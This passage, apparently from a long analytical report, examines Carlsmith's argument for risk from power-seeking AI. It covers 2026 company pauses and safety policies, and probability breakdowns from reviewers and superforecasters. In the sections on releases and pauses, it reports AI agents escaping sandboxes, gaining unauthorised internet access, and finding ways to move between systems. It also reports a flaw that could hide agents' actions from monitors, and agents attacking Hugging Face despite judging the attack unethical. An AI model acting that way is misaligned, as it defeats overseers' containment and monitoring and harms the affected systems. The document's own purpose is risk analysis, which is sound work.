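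AI can also cause harm without anybody deciding to release it. Carlsmith calls it unintentional deployment when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the outside world. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had no plans to sell, so deciding not to release it would not have stopped them. The comparison with aviation is therefore limited, because people who refuse to fly are mostly safe from plane crashes, but not buying AI products does not protect them from a system that escapes during training.

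### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2026 the leading companies had to make several decisions of the kind Carlsmith describes. One concerned Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The previous version committed the company to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold and it could not be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

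Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

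Whether other developers' risk-taking can justify a company's own depends on how the risks combine. Suppose four developers have each released a system with an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 7.8 per cent, and a fifth such release raises it to 9.6 per cent. The fifth developer adds 1.8 percentage points, almost the full 2 points it would have added had no one else released a system. If all five systems were likely to cause the same disaster, for example by giving terrorists the same recipe, the fifth would add much less. Anthropic's argument about safety research may still hold when the risks are independent, but the research then has to outweigh nearly the full risk of the company's own systems.

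In an appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both concerning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is one of the dangers Carlsmith describes. The policy leaves that decision to Anthropic's judgment, but if the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers' systems already pose, its board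 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reasoning.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, though GovAI's first reaction to the new version was rather negative. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments. The change supports the argument about competition, but it's evidence about promises rather than conduct, and later in the year Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required.

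### Releases and pauses

On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity risk, and it began releasing the model two days later. The main precaution was to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Axios, September 2026). The Critical level measures what a model can do, not whether it is misaligned. The release shows that a leading company will sell a very dangerous capability if it thinks it can control access. It doesn't show that OpenAI would sell a model it expected to seek power, and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it would not.

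Developers also paused some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time, because a research model had exploited a configuration mistake to get some access to the internet.

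The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, but no easy way to do so while hiding their activity from its monitors.

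Most of these repairs improved containment, making it harder for a model to get out, but did not directly change whether it would try. In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI controlled the system's circumstances and left open how far it had controlled the objectives. That may be a sensible use of 11 days, but it makes the pause little evidence of whether a developer would wait for a slow and expensive solution to misalignment itself.

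In 2021, Carlsmith predicted incidents of this kind, which he called warning shots, including agents that break out of contained environments, get unauthorised access to resources and manipulate reward channels. He thought such incidents should worry people greatly, but doubted they would be enough to get the problem solved. Recognising a problem does not solve it, and a quick repair may hide it. For example, a system that developers penalise for lying may learn to tell only lies they cannot detect. More capable systems will also be better at foreseeing which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings may become rarer without the danger shrinking. Some developers may also carry on even when the warnings are clear, as governments did with climate change, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about warming in the 1980s.

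The companies responded to their warnings much faster, within weeks and at some loss to themselves. This is evidence against the idea that competition leaves developers no room for caution. But the incidents were visible and embarrassing, and Carlsmith's argument relies most on failures that developers do not see before deployment.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), responds to the summer's events by calling on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, even if no worse aligned, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds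 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. The limits on pace depend on other companies and on help from governments, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions from that law for safety work.

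In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI risk is not fixed and depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, to allow more time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began to test a rule that keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days.

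The delay is an alignment tax that the company accepted voluntarily, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, the same month it went public and raised $81.3 billion.

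The evidence about competitors is weaker. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile post on a site that republishes other people's articles, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also says that Anthropic had put further general releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If this is accurate, Anthropic was slowing down while a close rival was not, which is the situation it gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause.

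Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, since a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants Congress to make leading developers assess risks before they train a new model or use it internally, and to let regulators block training or release. He also asks for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve the next one. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. Liability applies only after harm occurs and is limited by what the developer can pay, so the power to block training would cover cases that liability cannot.

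thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy adds to the pressure it complains about. Anthropic builds frontier models partly so that its good practices will spread to competitors, but by doing so it also encourages them to move faster towards superintelligence. Thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, in which case the bargain is a poor one. Whether he is right depends largely on how hard alignment is, because good practices that spread through the industry will be enough only if the problem is one that good practices can solve.

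### How hard does alignment have to be?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thinks that alignment is very hard, but argues that things could go wrong even if it were not, if the response is poor enough. Suppose the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned, is $2 billion on a release worth $20 billion. The tax is small next to the value of the release, but the developer would still lose money by paying it if the alignment work saved it only $1.8 billion. Even if the tax were low enough that each of five developers independently had a 90 per cent chance of paying it, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did not.

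Carlsmith raises the same possibility in his replies: "cases where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". These cases fall outside his premises, which require alignment to be much harder than building a misaligned system that is attractive to deploy. When he asked Soares which catastrophes the premises left out, Soares mainly had in mind systems that escape without anyone having found them attractive to deploy. In those cases too, the developer's security can matter as much as the difficulty of alignment.

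Some of what companies found in 2026 supports Soares's argument. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, The Straits Times reports. Brotli's developers had removed the cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so the versions in use stayed vulnerable. These were faults in security, not in any system's objectives, and people could fix them once they looked. They had remained because nobody had looked hard enough or because nobody had released an existing fix.

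An argument that assumes alignment is only moderately difficult therefore has to assume more human carelessness. Moderate difficulty would also make the danger easier to reduce. If alignment takes little extra work, a law requiring it of every developer adds little burden, and companies that already do it have a commercial reason to support the law. If alignment is as hard as Soares believes, a 90-day waiting period would be far too short.

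## How much of the risk estimate does each premise carry?

In April 2021, Carlsmith multiplied the conditional probabilities that he had given his six premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result was his estimate of the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises. The lowest of the 2021 figures was 40 per cent, which he gave to both the difficulty premise and the disempowerment premise. All six premises are necessary in the sense that a zero for any one makes the product zero. To say how much of the 5 per cent rests on difficulty, we need to define more exactly what it means for a premise to carry weight.

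### Where the six numbers come from

Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the timelines premise, that it will be possible to build APS systems by 2070, is his own forecast. He draws on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion but does not argue for the figure in his report, and he invites readers with other forecasts to use their own number.

He gives strong incentives a probability of 80 per cent because he expects many valuable tasks to need planning and strategic awareness. The other 20 per cent covers futures in which collections of specialised programs do those tasks, or neural networks do them without planning as he defines it. He says he is wary of his own feeling that a given task obviously requires a planner.

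Carlsmith gives the difficulty premise only 40 per cent because of two doubts. First, alignment may not be that hard, since training against visible power-seeking may go a long way if developers also keep some control over what the system can do and where. Second, it may not be much easier to build a misaligned system that developers would want to deploy. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the cruder problems, and is unsure how often a system will manage to deceive testers who are looking for deception. However, companies may misjudge a very profitable system or knowingly take the risk, which makes the premise more likely.

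He gives premise 4, that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, a probability of 65 per cent. This is higher than his doubts about difficulty might suggest because it takes the difficulty premise as given. If misaligned systems are much easier to build than aligned ones and the incentives to deploy them are strong, somebody probably will. The remaining 35 per cent reflects his expectation that smaller incidents will come first and provoke a response, that some of the systems will have short-term goals or limited abilities, and that nearly everyone involved will want to avoid a disaster costing about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina.

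Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent probability to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. He thinks a serious failure could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans that once seemed unthinkable. People have sometimes given up technologies that looked worth having. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and societies have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons. But these corrections could come too late if AI speeds up its own development. They could also fail if the alignment tax is high, or if a misaligned system behaves well for years after deployment and seeks power only once other failures have disrupted society enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

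Carlsmith gives 95 per cent to the last premise, that such disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and says he has not thought about it very much. Someone could reject it by holding that any sufficiently intelligent system will come to share the right goals and build a good future without us. Carlsmith doubts this. If people program a system to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. He does not rule out that people should one day share power with AI systems, but he wants people to make that choice knowingly.

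Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, for example because a system that nobody wanted to deploy escapes. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are much more worried about it than people in general.

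### Shares of the discount

One way to give each premise a share is to start at 100 per cent and measure how much each one lowers the total. The number of percentage points a premise removes depends on the order in which we multiply, so we use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Counted in halvings, 50 per cent is one halving below certainty, 25 per cent is two, and Carlsmith's total of 5.1 per cent is about 4.3. The difficulty premise accounts for 1.3 of these, or 31 per cent of the reduction.

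Another way to measure a premise's contribution is to treat it as certain and see how far the total risk estimate rises. Both calculations use Carlsmith's published figures, but he did not make them himself.

| Premise | Probability | Halvings | Share of the discount | Total if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 0.32 | 7.5% | 6.4% |
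| 3. Difficulty | 40% | 1.32 | 31% | 12.8% |
| 4. Damage | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 1.32 | 31% | 12.8% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 1.7% | 5.4% |

A large share means that Carlsmith's doubt about the premise is one of the main reasons his total is only 5 per cent, not that the premise strongly supports the conclusion. A premise that everyone accepted would have a share of zero, even though the argument would fail without it.

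The last column shows how much the dispute about difficulty could change the risk estimate. If experiments showed beyond doubt that aligned APS systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate would rise to about 13 per cent. If they persuaded him that Garfinkel's 15 per cent was right for this premise, it would fall to about 2 per cent. Both changes would be important, but neither would make catastrophe close to certain or negligible.

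Alignment difficulty accounts for a larger share of the discount as the first two premises become more probable. If we assume that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, the remaining four premises give a risk estimate of 9.9 per cent, and difficulty's share of the discount rises from 31 to 40 per cent.

These figures change much less if we divide the argument differently. In an appendix, Carlsmith uses only three premises, which are that APS systems become feasible (65 per cent), that alignment is much harder (35 per cent), and that the misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). Difficulty then accounts for 34 per cent of the discount, and treating it as certain again raises the total to 13 per cent. His figure for difficulty is a little lower here because it also covers futures without strong incentives, where a misaligned system is less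 likely to seem worth deploying. The two figures are consistent if he would put the premise at about 15 per cent in those futures, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

The same arithmetic limits which changes could have raised the total from 5 to 10 per cent between 2021 and 2022. If only one premise changed, either difficulty or disempowerment would have had to rise to about 78 per cent. Raising both to about 56 per cent would also have been enough. Raising any other premise alone, even to 100 per cent, would not.

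### Where the reviewers disagreed

A premise can also matter because it is the one that people who reach different conclusions disagree about. The table shows, in per cent, the probabilities that Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave in their own estimates. Their overall estimates are not always the product of the six numbers, because some reviewers adjusted their totals or estimated them directly.

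| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
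| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous A | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous B | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Eleven reviewers estimated the probability that alignment is difficult, and seven of them put it higher than Carlsmith did. They were not a random sample of experts, so their estimates are weak evidence about expert opinion in general. But among these reviewers, doubt about difficulty was not the usual reason for a low total risk estimate.

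The pairs in the table are more informative than the averages. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both gave difficulty 40 per cent, but Aschenbrenner's total was ten times lower, at 0.5 per cent. He expected APS systems later, thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI advanced in a sudden leap or many systems deceived them together, and thought the values of any systems left in charge might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. One anonymous reviewer gave difficulty 80 per cent but had a total of only 2 per cent, because they expected earlier incidents and the response to them to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace doubted the difficulty premise, but his 10 per cent for timelines lowered his total more. With Carlsmith's 65 per cent for timelines, his total would have been about 11 per cent.

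Garfinkel's six numbers give an overall risk estimate about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's. Alignment difficulty explains 39 per cent of that gap on the log scale, more than any other premise, followed by timelines at 30 per cent.

We can do a similar calculation for the whole group because a reviewer's total, measured in halvings, is the sum of contributions from the six premises. The variation among totals therefore divides exactly into six parts, one per premise. A premise's part is large if reviewers differ widely about it and those who doubt it also tend to have low risk estimates. The results below cover the ten reviewers with a figure for every premise, and take the product of each reviewer's figures as their risk estimate.

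| Premise | Share of the variation | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 19% |
| Incentives | 9% | 4% |
| Difficulty | 46% | 24% |
| Damage | 7% | 18% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 10% |

With Thorstad in the group, difficulty looks like the main source of disagreement. Without him, it accounts for no more of the disagreement than disempowerment does, and timelines and damage account for nearly as much. Thorstad has this effect because he gives difficulty 0.1 per cent, which is about ten halvings below certainty, whereas the next lowest estimate in this group, Garfinkel's 15 per cent, is fewer than three. This isn't a reason to ignore his estimate, since someone who accepts his arguments about power-seeking should give the premise a very low probability. But even if he adopted Carlsmith's 40 per cent for difficulty, his total would be 400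 times larger and still under 0.01 per cent, because he gives disempowerment only 0.5 per cent.

Two of the reviewers thought that multiplying many steps biases the total downward. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each step somewhere near a half, which pushes a six-step argument towards 1 in 64 and a three-step argument towards 1 in 8, whatever the subject. He adds that if the first few premises come true, there is probably a common cause that makes the later ones likely too, so their conditional probabilities should be close to 1. His own quick figures came to 77 per cent over three steps and 69 per cent over six, which he took as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that asking how an AI would disempower humanity makes people forget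 how hard it is to reach a situation in which none of many developers ever releases such a system. Carlsmith agreed that correlations matter, but replied that some arguments do have many steps, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He also regards three premises as close to the minimum for this argument. His three-premise version also gives about 5 per cent, although he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

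If Soares is right, difficulty has a larger share of the discount than the first calculation suggests. With damage raised to 90 per cent and disempowerment to 80 per cent because of correlation, as in Lifland's figures, and Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the total becomes 14 per cent and difficulty accounts for 47 per cent of the remaining discount. Carlsmith said in his replies that he was considering raising his figure for disempowerment for a similar reason, since a world with a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to one where people lose control.

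### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by people with strong prediction records, whom it calls superforecasters, also asked a group of them to forecast Carlsmith's premises. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform and revised their answers. These are the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023, with the share of the discount calculated from them.

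| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Share of their discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 4% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 9% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 22% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 49% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 15% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the difficulty premise and to the premises about timelines and incentives. Their medians for these three premises multiply to 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent. They were much more sceptical about what would follow, and their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent.

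Because the two differences partly cancel, the superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree on the chance that misaligned power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The superforecasters' medians imply about 10 per cent, and Carlsmith's figures imply 13.5 per cent. They disagree about whether people would then get the situation under control. Even if the superforecasters became certain that alignment is as difficult as the argument claims, the overall risk implied by their medians would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent.

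The forecasters also estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, and their median answer was 1 per cent, about five times the product of the medians. The two figures can differ because the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on another. If Soares's objection is right, we would also expect the direct estimate to be higher.

Some of the forecasters' doubt about disempowerment may be about timing, because every premise has to come true by 2070. When the same project asked about existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070, the median answer was 6 per cent. The two questions differ in other ways too, but a forecaster could think that misaligned AI will cause great damage in the 2060s but not disempower everyone until after 2070.

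The superforecasters' 40 per cent for the last premise is harder to interpret. Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends mostly on what makes the future valuable, and a good record at predicting elections does not obviously help with that. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to them on this premise. Replacing their figure with his 95 per cent would raise the overall estimate only to 0.5 per cent, so the main disagreement is still about damage and disempowerment. Carlsmith said the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much, partly because few of their written arguments persuaded him and partly because superforecasters have less of a proven record on questions about the distant future.

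### Compared with the maximizer assumption

We can put the older argument into the same form by keeping Carlsmith's figures for timelines, incentives, disempowerment and catastrophe and replacing the two premises in between. Let M be the probability that the systems people deploy will include utility maximizers. To be as generous as possible to the older argument, suppose that every such maximizer is certain to seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage. The total is then:

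0.65 × 0.80 × M × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20 × M

Carlsmith does not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from his numbers. If M, the probability that AI systems will be maximizers, is 100 per cent, the total risk is about 20 per cent, nearly four times his own estimate. Setting premises 3 and 4 to 100 per cent gives the same result. If M is 10 per cent, the total is 2 per cent. The two arguments give the same estimate when M is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26 per cent, so the older argument gives a higher estimate only if M is above that.

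The threshold for M rises if a maximizer is not certain to do a trillion dollars of damage. Some maximizers would do no harm at all, such as Gallow's example of one that shuts itself down in its first second. If a maximizer has only a 50 per cent chance of doing that much damage, M has to exceed 52 per cent. Treating the damage as certain also assumes that alignment is difficult, because a maximizer with a good goal would have no reason to do the damage. Anyone who thinks that designers might succeed in giving it such a goal has to lower the 20 per cent accordingly.

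The comparison is also unfair to the older argument because it uses Carlsmith's 40 per cent for disempowerment. An agent that never settles for less than the best outcome might be much harder to stop than the systems he had in mind. If the disempowerment figure were 80 per cent for maximizers, the threshold would fall to 13 per cent.

Carlsmith's APS systems include the maximizers of older arguments, provided they are highly capable and plan with an accurate model of what power would do for them. People are therefore at least as likely to build APS systems as to build maximizers of this kind, and probably much more likely, because APS systems also include planners that maximize nothing. But knowing that a system is an APS system lets us predict less about its behaviour than knowing that it is such a maximizer, and the difficulty premise, at 40 per cent, supplies only part of the missing information.

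Leaving aside cases where alignment is easy and people fail anyway, 26 per cent is also the highest probability of deployed maximizers that fits both Carlsmith's figures and the generous assumption that such systems are sure to do a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose someone accepts that assumption and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that deployed systems will include maximizers. The maximizers would be APS systems, so this person must also give at least a 50 per cent chance that some deployed APS system does that much damage. Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4 give that outcome 26 per cent, so this person would have to raise them.

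### Newer estimates

Most estimates published since 2023 have been for the conclusion as a whole. The largest regular survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered that version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

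The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The response rate was about 10 per cent, and the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts thinks this sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies.

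A median of 10 per cent is close to Carlsmith's figure of May 2022, but it covers extinction or disempowerment by any route, including deliberate misuse, and has no deadline of 2070. Two researchers could also reach 10 per cent from opposite beliefs about alignment. One might think that alignment is very hard but that people will respond well to early failures, and the other that alignment is fairly easy but that companies will be reckless. Their estimates alone would not show which of them would change their mind after an experiment like those on GPT-6 Astra.

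The survey does contain some evidence about single steps. Portfolio reports that researchers now see an even chance by 2042 of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2047 in the previous round. This standard is more demanding than Carlsmith's for an APS system, and 2042 is well before 2070, so the result supports a higher figure for timelines than his 65 per cent. But the answer depends heavily on wording. Researchers who estimated when every occupation could be automated put the even chance at 2098. On a question closer to alignment difficulty, 46 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. But people can be very concerned about something they think improbable, so this does not give a probability for the premise.

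IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, in three anonymous rounds. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The categories are types of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power, so the results don't show which step of an argument like Carlsmith's the experts would doubt. The study also counts losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

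Individual researchers have given higher numbers, again without breaking them down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down. His figure therefore excludes these responses, which mainly affect premises 4 and 5 in Carlsmith's argument and are one of the main reasons Carlsmith's total is lower. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing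 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He gave the lower figure even assuming no further progress on alignment, which suggests that he now thinks existing methods are much closer to sufficient. His estimate fell by a factor of 5 to 10, so if the whole change came from the difficulty premise, and he had previously given that premise a probability of 90 per cent, he would now have to give it 9 to 18 per cent, close to Garfinkel's figure. Transformer's own view is that recent progress leaves some of the biggest problems unsolved.

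## Who has to prove that alignment is hard, or that it is easy?

Dalrymple and Transformer disagree about how much of the alignment problem is left. Nobody has proved either view, so it matters which side has the burden of proof.

"Burden" can mean two things here. A premise bears a burden in an argument if the conclusion would be much weaker without it. A person bears a burden of proof if other people may reasonably refuse to accept a claim, or to act on it, until that person produces evidence. If the judge in a criminal trial excludes a fingerprint, a witness's testimony may have to support more of the case, but the prosecution still has to prove guilt.

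The older argument assumed that AI systems maximize utility, so the step from almost any goal to power-seeking seemed to follow by definition, and people who made the argument thought they owed little evidence for it. Without that assumption, the conclusion depends much more on evidence that alignment is hard. But it remains unclear whether we should doubt that alignment is hard until someone supports the claim, or take the claim seriously until someone refutes it. The debate about AI has no rule for assigning the burden of proof, as a court does.

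### Thorstad on those who predict catastrophe

Thorstad thinks that people who predict catastrophe need to give a positive argument for it. He calls it a strong claim that AIs will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and says it needs "a correspondingly strong argument". He had already criticised Carlsmith's report in a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the Risks".

Thorstad's best reason is that the claim already attracts a great deal of money and political attention. In 2023 the British prime minister convened an international summit on existential risk from AI, in 2024 the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million to work on it, and California's legislature passed a bill aimed largely at it. He argues that concern on this scale needs correspondingly strong support, because doubts about the risk would make work on poverty, global health or climate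 change relatively more attractive.

He then argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments provide that support. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) sets out five challenges to the theorems, and his later paper develops three against the results of Turner and colleagues. One is a thought experiment called the Dreamland Problem. Suppose that staying switched on gives an agent nine possible end states and shutting down gives it one. By the option-counting calculation, 90 per cent of randomly drawn goals are best served by staying on. If the off state is replaced with Dreamland, a network of 90 states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep, the same calculation finds that 90 out of 99 goals, or 91 per cent, are best served by going there.

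If we trust this result, developers can avoid the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all 90 states are much the same, we give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that reply. Either way, the theorems do not show a danger that would be hard to fix.

Thorstad's case against the informal arguments is weaker. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it for sensible moral reasons. He infers that capable systems won't need their goals spelled out in a primitive way and will be less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. But a model's answer to a moral question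 is poor evidence of what it will do in pursuit of a goal. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face realised the attack was unethical and carried it out anyway. The incident shows that a system can understand a moral objection without acting on it, but not that severe misalignment is likely, since the attack was far less harmful than giving everyone cancer.

Showing that an argument fails does not show that its conclusion is very improbable. If someone shows that a proof is invalid, we should return to whatever we believed before we saw it. Thorstad gave the difficulty premise a probability of 0.1 per cent. That is also a strong claim, and criticizing other people's arguments is not enough to support it.

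Sceptics sometimes make causal claims too. A common one is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, partly by increasing hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk increased investment. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment in generative AI, and that extra investment could support work on both present and future harms. They also note that scepticism about existential risk has appeared mostly in the media and has had little rigorous academic treatment.

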